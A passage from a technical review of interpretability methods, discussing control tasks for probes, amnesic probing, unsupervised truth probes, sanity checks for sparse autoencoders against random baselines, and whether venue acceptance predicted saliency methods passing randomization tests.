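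Even when counting bits, which ELMo layer appears to represent parts of speech better still depends on whether the researcher subtracts the control. The real tags need fewer bits on layer 1 than on layer 2, which favors layer 1. But the gap between the control and real tasks, which corresponds to selectivity, favors layer 2, at 602 thousand bits compared with 419 thousand on layer 1. That gap may again be larger only because words are harder to identify on layer 2.

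The evidence on untrained networks is clearer. Voita and Titov randomized all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors and repeated the comparison on seven tasks. For part of speech, first-layer accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 thousand bits. The code was longer for the random network on all seven tasks. This supports the view that ELMo's training made linguistic information easier to extract, even where accuracy changed little.

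### When the network helps with random labels

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case in which selectivity was misleading. They had GPT-2 itself produce the tag, rather than training a separate classifier on its vectors. To do this, they kept GPT-2's weights fixed and learned a string of vectors, called a prefix, which they placed before the sentence. They compared this method with ordinary probes on both the trained network and one with random weights.

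| Network and method | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained, MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained, linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random, prefix | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random, MLP probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random, linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained network. Yet it learns almost nothing from a random network, where always guessing the most common tag scores 12.58% on the real task. Li and colleagues argue that if control accuracy came from the probe alone, the choice of network should not matter. It mattered a great deal for all three methods. A network's vectors can therefore help with the control task even though the labels are random, because the probe still has to recognize each word.

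This is a good argument against treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone. It is weaker evidence that the prefix only extracts what GPT-2 already represents. The prefix acts through all of GPT-2's layers, so it can use the trained network's ability to learn a new task. Its poor score on the random network may only mean that a prefix cannot steer a network that does nothing useful. Li and colleagues mention that noise in the random network may hinder learning.

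### Encoded and used

Even a highly selective probe cannot show that a network uses what the probe finds. To test this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer.

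They also trained networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, and used an MLP to probe both kinds of network for tense. For networks with an LSTM encoder that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe's accuracy was 82.79% on the past-tense network and 82.93% on the mixed-tense one. Guessing would score 50%. Experiments with singular and plural subjects and objects gave similar results. The probe's training and test sentences had different target words, so it could not have memorized the answers.

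Most of the information about tense probably came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors were initialized randomly instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. An earlier study that probed such a network would have attributed information from the word vectors to training on the sentence task.

Tense may have varied in some of the control's training pairs, because an automatic parser chose the past-tense sentences and its labels matched the original probing labels in only 89.37% of cases. Still, a few mislabelled sentences are unlikely to explain why the two networks differed by only 0.14 points.

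Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly by removing a property from BERT's final vectors and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until the classifier did hardly better than guessing the most common label. Removing a single direction $w$ from a vector $h$ gives

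$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Removing the direction $w = (1,0)$ from $h = (3,4)$ leaves $(0,4)$. Removing any direction may damage the vectors, so the team also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and its word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
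|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Removing phrase boundaries did not hurt it, although a probe could find them easily. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09, but six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

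The evidence for dependency labels is weak, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions and removing dimensions at random was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave each property back as an extra input and retrained the final step. This restored word prediction to 92.7% for fine part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so the procedure had removed more than the labels.

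In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was mostly copying. When the team hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was about 57% before any removal. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy exactly as much as removing random directions. Removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. The finding that BERT does not use phrase boundaries therefore holds only when the word is visible. The finding for part of speech held in both conditions.

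### A truth probe without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022; ICLR 2023) introduced contrast-consistent search, a probe that aims to find which statements a language model represents as true and is trained without labels. The method turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and records the model's vector for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word the statement contains.

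A linear probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term rewards confidence. For $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$.

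This probe is trained without labels, so it cannot memorize answers as Hewitt and Liang's probes did. However, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features satisfy its objective as well as truth does. For any binary feature $h$ of the question, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms of the objective zero.

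For example, $h$ could be 1 if the question mentions an animal. Each cell below shows $p^+$ and $p^-$.

| Question | Truth probe | Animal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Do whales breathe air? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Do whales lay eggs? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both probes have zero loss on every question, as does a probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true.

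This argument shows that the objective does not define truth, but the method may not find an irrelevant feature in practice, because a linear probe is more limited than the argument assumes. Both statements about whales mention an animal, so a direction that only detects animals would give them similar probabilities and a high loss. For an irrelevant feature to produce a low loss, the model would need a direction that combines the topic with the answer.

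The probe's result therefore depends on which directions stand out in the model's vectors. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. Checking the probe against known answers helps but cannot rule out a feature that happens to agree with the truth on those questions.

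### Controls in recent studies

Reporting selectivity does not help if the control is too easy to beat. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) probed several language models for whether two countries share a border. Accuracy was 81% to 87%, and selectivity was 0.30 to 0.37. The control shuffled the labels of the country pairs, which left no pattern that could carry over to new pairs, so control accuracy was about 50% for every model. Subtracting it only compares the probe with guessing and does not measure how much the probe can memorize.

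A comparison with random networks is more demanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper describes a similar test for language models, in which a BERT with entirely random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on the averaged activations still predicted whether a review was positive with better than trivial accuracy. Random vectors distinguish one word from another, so a probe can learn which words tend to occur in bad reviews.

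The paper's appendix turns this into a statistical test. A researcher trains the same probe on $B$ randomized copies of the network and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 100 random networks, the test changed the conclusions considerably:

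| Property and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech, BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Location of places, Pythia-160m | Every layer is better | The final layers are better |

The sentiment result does not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The probes had only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers but did not reach statistical significance. Similarly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that BERT's other layers contain no information about parts of speech, since the word vectors already contain much of it. The test measures what training added, which is usually what researchers want to know.

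In the third experiment, the random networks kept Pythia's trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were random. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which is good evidence that they add or preserve geographic information, though much of that information was already in the word vectors.

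In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted control tasks to a different shortcut in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They prompted two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to reason step by step. They copied the activations at each word or word fragment of this reasoning, one at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. They trained a linear probe to predict this label for each of 25 tasks in each model, for a total of 50 probes.

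Activations from early in the reasoning are labeled recovering more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to test for this. The origin control assigns one random label to each position, just as Hewitt and Liang assigned one random tag to each word. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves only each position's success rate.

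The team measured performance as the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering example above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Probe | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes against the within-position control, with averages of 0.284 and 0.263, and for 49 against the origin control. The exception was Qwen's probe for a task on judging causes, which scored 0.524, hardly better than chance. Its selectivity against the within-position control was positive only because that control scored below 0.5. For most of the other probes, the margins are large and position alone cannot explain the results.

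These controls show that the activations encode more than position, but not that the models use the information the probes detect. Mehrafarin and Konstas also intervened on the models by building a direction for each question from the averages of its recovering and failed activations, then turning the activations of the immediate-answer run toward it. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for LLaMA and from 52% to 86% for Qwen.

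Part of the improvement comes from using the correct answers to choose the recovering activations. The directions also differ from those the probes learned, and averaging them over all the questions in a task removed the improvement. The intervention therefore shows that activations from the reasoning can change a model's answer, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the pattern the probes detect across questions.

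## Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Unlike most probes, sparse autoencoders need no labels. They split a model's activations into thousands of "features", and researchers work out what each feature represents, usually by asking another language model. The descriptions are often plausible, but that doesn't show they reflect anything the model has learned.

### Training, labelling and scoring

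Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap, so this works only if few features are active at once. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these directions.

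Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $c$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^T c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

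The directions $f_i$ are the rows of the matrix $M$, and together they form the dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c\rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Every feature direction has length 1, since otherwise the network could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

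Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the activation vector is $(3,4)$. The first two directions rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third alone also rebuilds it exactly, with an activation of 5, so the penalty is lower when the single feature is used.

Later designs usually give the encoder and decoder separate weights and limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active features for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns the thresholds above which features become active.

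A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Cunningham and colleagues used a method from OpenAI in which a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description. A language model then uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be in other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For the first five features in one layer, the scores ranged from −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object" to 0.57 for a feature that responded mainly to the number 5.

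On average, the features scored much higher than neurons, random directions and the components found by principal and independent component analysis, two standard ways of decomposing activations. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. In the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2024, the team concluded from these scores and some editing experiments that sparse autoencoders can resolve superposition in language models. The group's earlier post, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, had already presented the higher scores as evidence that networks represent features as directions only weakly tied to neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted features from a one-layer language model, and Anthropic, which published the work, presented them as better units of analysis than neurons.

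The random directions were a weak baseline. Cunningham and colleagues set negative activations along these directions to zero but did not otherwise limit how often the directions were active. A direction that is active in much of the text is hard to describe, whether or not it is meaningful.

Researchers can make stricter comparisons by randomizing either the language model or the dictionary. Randomizing the model tests whether the scores depend on what it has learned, while randomizing the dictionary tests whether they depend on what the autoencoder has learned.

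### Randomizing the language model

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) compares five versions of Pythia models, which are transformers with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Vectors for the input tokens | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
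| Re-randomized, token vectors kept | Trained | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with the trained vectors' mean and variance | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

They trained a separate TopK autoencoder for each tested layer of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, wrote the descriptions and was tested in two ways. In "detection", it judged which passages contained tokens that activated the feature. In "fuzzing", it judged whether the marked tokens in a passage were the right ones. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

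On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and randomized models were also closer to each other in reconstruction quality than either was to the noise control. Randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap with the trained models narrowed as the models grew. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results for the two model sizes tested.

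The noise control helps explain the overlap. Like a probe on an untrained network, an autoencoder can learn to recognize individual tokens even when the model's weights are random. When the noise control gives a token a different vector each time it appears, the scores drop sharply.

Heap and colleagues also showed why random weights need not destroy sparse structure. Suppose an input is a combination of a few active features, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

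$$Wx = (WD)z + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

The same few features are still active, but their directions are different. In small experiments, a random two-layer network even made data without such structure easier to rebuild from a few features. The team could not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

A sparse autoencoder may describe a random network faithfully, because the network still preserves information about which token it received. Heap and colleagues' test also differs from the randomization test for saliency maps, which compares two maps of the same image. They compared the average scores of separately trained dictionaries, which can be the same even when the dictionaries contain very different features.

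### Features tied to single tokens

The dictionaries did differ. For each feature, the team measured how its activation was spread over different tokens in the passages that activated it most. If token $t$ accounts for a share $p_t$ of the activation, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four different tokens has an entropy of 1.39. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomized models it was usually lower and did not rise.

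Only the trained Pythia-6.9B had features that combined high entropy with high scores, meaning that they responded to many tokens that a single description still covered. This combination is better evidence that a feature is meaningful than high entropy alone, which also appeared in the noise control. In the randomized versions, features that responded to more tokens generally scored lower. Averaging over all features hides this difference between the trained and randomized models.

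A written description can make a feature that responds to a single token seem to represent an abstract concept. In one fully randomized model, a feature's strongest activations were all on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". According to its description, the feature represented people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only the description might think that a network with random weights had learned about authority.

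Bricken and colleagues had earlier got a different result with a one-layer transformer. When they trained a sparse autoencoder on a version with random weights, its features scored clearly lower than those from the trained model. Many responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file", and the team could not make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues consider this result consistent with their own finding that the gap between trained and random models was larger for their smallest models. But the two studies also scored features differently, so model size may not be the only reason their results differ.

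### Randomizing the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary's directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
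- **Frozen encoder:** random directions determine what activates each feature, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used dictionaries of 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. To test interpretability, GPT-4o mini described 200 features and then predicted which passages activated each one, given 50 that did and 50 that didn't.

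For sparse probing, the team found the feature whose activation best separated two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a probe on it. For causal editing, they learned which feature activations to copy from one word to another. Copying them from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, should make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

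In the paper's headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures use the best baseline for each measure, which is the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing and the frozen decoder for probing. The table gives separate results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

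| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched full training on every measure. The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the baselines with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still train the encoder. The soft-frozen decoder's high score therefore doesn't show that random activation patterns are interpretable. The frozen-encoder baseline tests this more directly, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

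The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their name suggests. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned in training. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter version, with a minimum similarity of 0.95, is better evidence because training can supply at most 10% of a direction's squared length. Its editing score was still 0.681 and its probing score 0.637.

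Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B. In these tests, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts intact, so these results are weak evidence about either kind of dictionary. The probing gap was sometimes larger than in the main results. On the later Gemma layer, a fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder scored 0.813 and its best baseline scored 0.736.

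Across all these settings, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each autoencoder had only three runs, so the comparisons with no significant difference are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good. The baselines fall short of full training, but they come close enough to change how the scores should be read. If a dictionary of random directions scores 0.69 in probing, a trained dictionary's 0.72 is evidence of only a small improvement. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in such a large dictionary some features will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

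### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features in a real model's activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a hierarchical design called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

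In a more realistic version of the experiment, where some features were far more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

The low percentages look less severe if features are weighted by how often they occur, because the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common ones. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK may therefore have missed little of what was usually active, although a researcher may still be looking for a rare feature.

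On Gemma's activations, frozen baselines came about as close to full training with TopK as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artifact of the simplified data. That doesn't follow, because the comparison relies on the same scores that the paper shows to be poor evidence of feature recovery. TopK also recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, a separate artificial dataset with correlated features.

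### Checking the scoring methods

Some of the scores have a more basic weakness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Share of activating pictures it covers | Share of covered pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
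| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" scores the same as "animal" on the first measure and the same as "dog" on the second. The overlap is highest for the right answer. It is the number of pictures that fit both the description and the neuron, divided by the number that fit at least one.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for methods that score descriptions. The missing-labels test removes a random half of a correct description's positive labels, and the extra-labels test doubles their number by adding random ones. Either change should lower the score. Only five of 18 scoring methods passed both tests: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap and the area under the precision-recall curve. The team considers passing necessary but not sufficient for a good scoring method.

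Correlation failed the extra-labels test when half the examples came from the feature's strongest activations and half were random. Cunningham and colleagues had reported scores with this kind of sampling, which can make broad descriptions of rare features look accurate. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of passages, all about chess, and its description is "games", which fits 2% of passages. In a test with 50 activating and 50 other passages, the description would be wrong about one passage on average, for an accuracy of about 99%. But in ordinary text, only 5% of the passages about games would activate the feature.

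The interpretability test that Korznikov and colleagues used has the same even split, so it probably shares this weakness. But a better scoring method would not by itself separate trained models from random ones, because a feature in a random network that responds only to "papers" would rightly get a perfect score for the description "the word papers".

### A finding that survived a random dictionary

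Researchers can also use a random dictionary to check a particular finding. In October 2026, Chen, Le and colleagues did this in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 900 examples of calls to software functions and measured how its internal activity changed. For 500 passages, they recorded which pairs of features, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, were active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. To compare two models, they divided the number of pairs on both models' lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share 9,675 pairs, the similarity is $9{,}675/10{,}325$, or 0.937.

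They then replaced the trained dictionary with 32,768 random directions, keeping the same number of directions active. As a reference, they used the differences among six models trained by reinforcement learning.

| | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity among the reference models | 0.963 | 0.880 |
| Similarity of the original and fine-tuned models | 0.937 | 0.840 |
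| Difference, in standard deviations | −15.9 | −16.4 |

The change from fine-tuning was just as clear with random directions as with the trained dictionary. This is good evidence that the change is a property of the model's activations rather than of the trained dictionary, though the team tried only one set of random directions. They also showed, using the trained dictionary, that the change was larger than the differences between repeated fine-tuning runs, but they did not repeat that comparison with the random directions.

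The trained dictionary was needed only to name the features. Most of the pairs that disappeared led to a single feature, which the team describes as responding to numbers, whitespace and markup. The random dictionary supports the claim that something changed but cannot confirm that description. Chen and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features, which is another reason to treat the names of individual features with caution.

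### Arguments in defence of sparse autoencoders

Published defences have focused on whether the features are useful. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, which *Methodological disaster zone* describes as a response to the AxBench benchmark, is about changing a model's behaviour. Success at steering would show that some features are useful, but would not make the interpretability scores more reliable.

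The critics do not claim that the features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture learned information that the average scores miss. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A chess position can be checked against the rules and the board, which is a more objective test than a language model's description. But the result may not carry over to ordinary text, where many meaningful features are tied to particular words.

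For new autoencoder designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data and reporting the gap on each measure, with several runs where possible. A large gap would be evidence that the autoencoder has learned something the baselines lack. To show that the language model had learned it too, researchers would also need to compare the model with a randomized version.

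## Whether acceptance at a venue signalled faithfulness

Readers often take acceptance at a major conference or journal as a sign that a method works. The randomization results allow a rough check of this for saliency methods. If reviewers could recognize faithful methods, methods accepted at main conferences and journals should have passed the randomization tests more often than those that appeared only at workshops or as preprints.

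### Venues, evidence and results

Most of the saliency methods appeared at machine learning conferences (ICLR or ICML) or computer vision conferences (ICCV or ECCV). *PLOS ONE* and *Pattern Recognition* are journals. The table lists each method under the first main conference or journal that accepted it, even if a workshop version came earlier.

| Method | Venue | Kind of review | Evidence in the paper | Randomization result |
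|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ICLR 2014 | Workshop | Example pictures, localization | Passes |
| Deconvnet | ECCV 2014 | Main conference | Example pictures, covering parts of images | Fails |
| Guided backpropagation | ICLR 2015 | Workshop | Example pictures | Fails |
| LRP, z+ version | *PLOS ONE*, 2015 | Journal | Derivation, example pictures, changing pixels | Fails |
| Gradient times input | Preprint, 2016 | None | Mathematical argument | Disputed |
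| Excitation backpropagation | ECCV 2016 | Main conference | Localization | Fails |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | *Pattern Recognition*, 2017 | Journal | Derivation, example pictures | Fails |
| Integrated gradients | ICML 2017 | Main conference | Axioms, example pictures | Disputed |
| DeepLIFT | ICML 2017 | Main conference | Deleting pixels, simulated DNA | Passes |
| SmoothGrad | ICML 2017 | Workshop | Example pictures | Passes |
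| Grad-CAM | ICCV 2017 | Main conference | Localization, user studies, comparison with occlusion | Passes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | ICCV 2017 | Main conference | User studies, example pictures | Fails |
| PatternAttribution | ICLR 2018 | Main conference | Analysis of linear models, removing patches, example pictures | Fails |
| RectGrad | ICCV 2019 | Workshop | Example pictures, numerical comparisons | Fails |

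The copy of the guided backpropagation paper that Springenberg and colleagues keep on their university's website is headed "Accepted as a workshop contribution at ICLR 2015".

Some of the verdicts need qualifying. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are disputed because their signed scores respond to the weights while their absolute scores largely do not. Plain LRP would belong with them, since it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. The result for excitation backpropagation applies to its basic form. Its inventors also published a contrastive form, which subtracts a second map to make the explanation depend more on the class.

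### Counting the passes

Without the two disputed methods, two of the eight methods from main conferences and journals passed (Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT). Two of the four workshop methods passed (the gradient and SmoothGrad). The workshop methods, which were less heavily reviewed, therefore had the higher pass rate, 50% compared with 25%, but with so few methods a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

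Fisher's exact test puts a number on this. It takes as given that four of the twelve methods passed, and considers all 495 ways of choosing four methods from twelve. The probability that exactly $k$ of the four come from the main conferences and journals is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{8}{k}\binom{4}{4-k}}{\binom{12}{4}}$$

| Passes among the eight | Passes among the four | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
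| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 3 | 32 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 2 | 168 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 1 | 224 | 0.453 |
| 4 | 0 | 70 | 0.141 |

The p-value is the total probability of the actual result and all other results that are no more likely, which is $(168 + 1 + 32 + 70)/495$, or 0.55. If the venue had nothing to do with passing, a split at least this unusual would occur more than half the time.

The test also could not have produced a significant result in favour of peer review. Even if all four passes had come from main conferences and journals and none from workshops, the p-value would have been $103/495$, or 0.21, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between pass rates of 25% and 50%, a researcher would need about 58 independent methods in each group.

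The disputed methods hardly affect the result. If both count as passes, the pass rates are three of nine and three of five. If both count as failures, they are two of nine and two of five. The p-value is 0.58 either way.

The methods are also far from independent. The z+ version of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation use the same formula in most layers, so their three failures are nearly one failure counted three times. Merging them changes the counts to two of six against two of four, which is the most likely split by chance, so the p-value becomes 1. Among the workshop methods, SmoothGrad averages gradients and RectGrad is a variant of guided backpropagation. The twelve methods may represent only about half a dozen separate ideas.

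Passing the sanity checks is a weak standard, since the gradient method passed but ranked pixels worse than chance in the remove-and-retrain benchmark. Researchers also chose which methods to test this way, and they mostly chose popular ones with available code. The count therefore cannot show whether acceptance signalled faithfulness.

### How much of acceptance is chance

Even with many more methods, the comparison would be imprecise, because a conference's decision depends partly on which reviewers a paper gets. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited an experiment they had run as program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. For the 166 papers that completed both reviews, the decisions were as follows:

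| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9% (printed as 25.0% in the paper). Two committees that each accepted a random 23.5% of papers would have disagreed on about 36%. Before seeing the results, Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was around 30%, so people who knew the process expected roughly this much disagreement. Many of them were surprised, though, that either committee would have accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

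Acceptance still provided some information. A paper that the first committee accepted had a 51% chance of being accepted by the second, compared with 18% for a paper that the first rejected.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports disagreement on 23% of papers, and rerunning the process would again have changed about half of the accepted list. The conference had grown enormously since the first experiment, so its size does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement.

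Cortes and Lawrence trace the noise to the reviewers' individual opinions. They model the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

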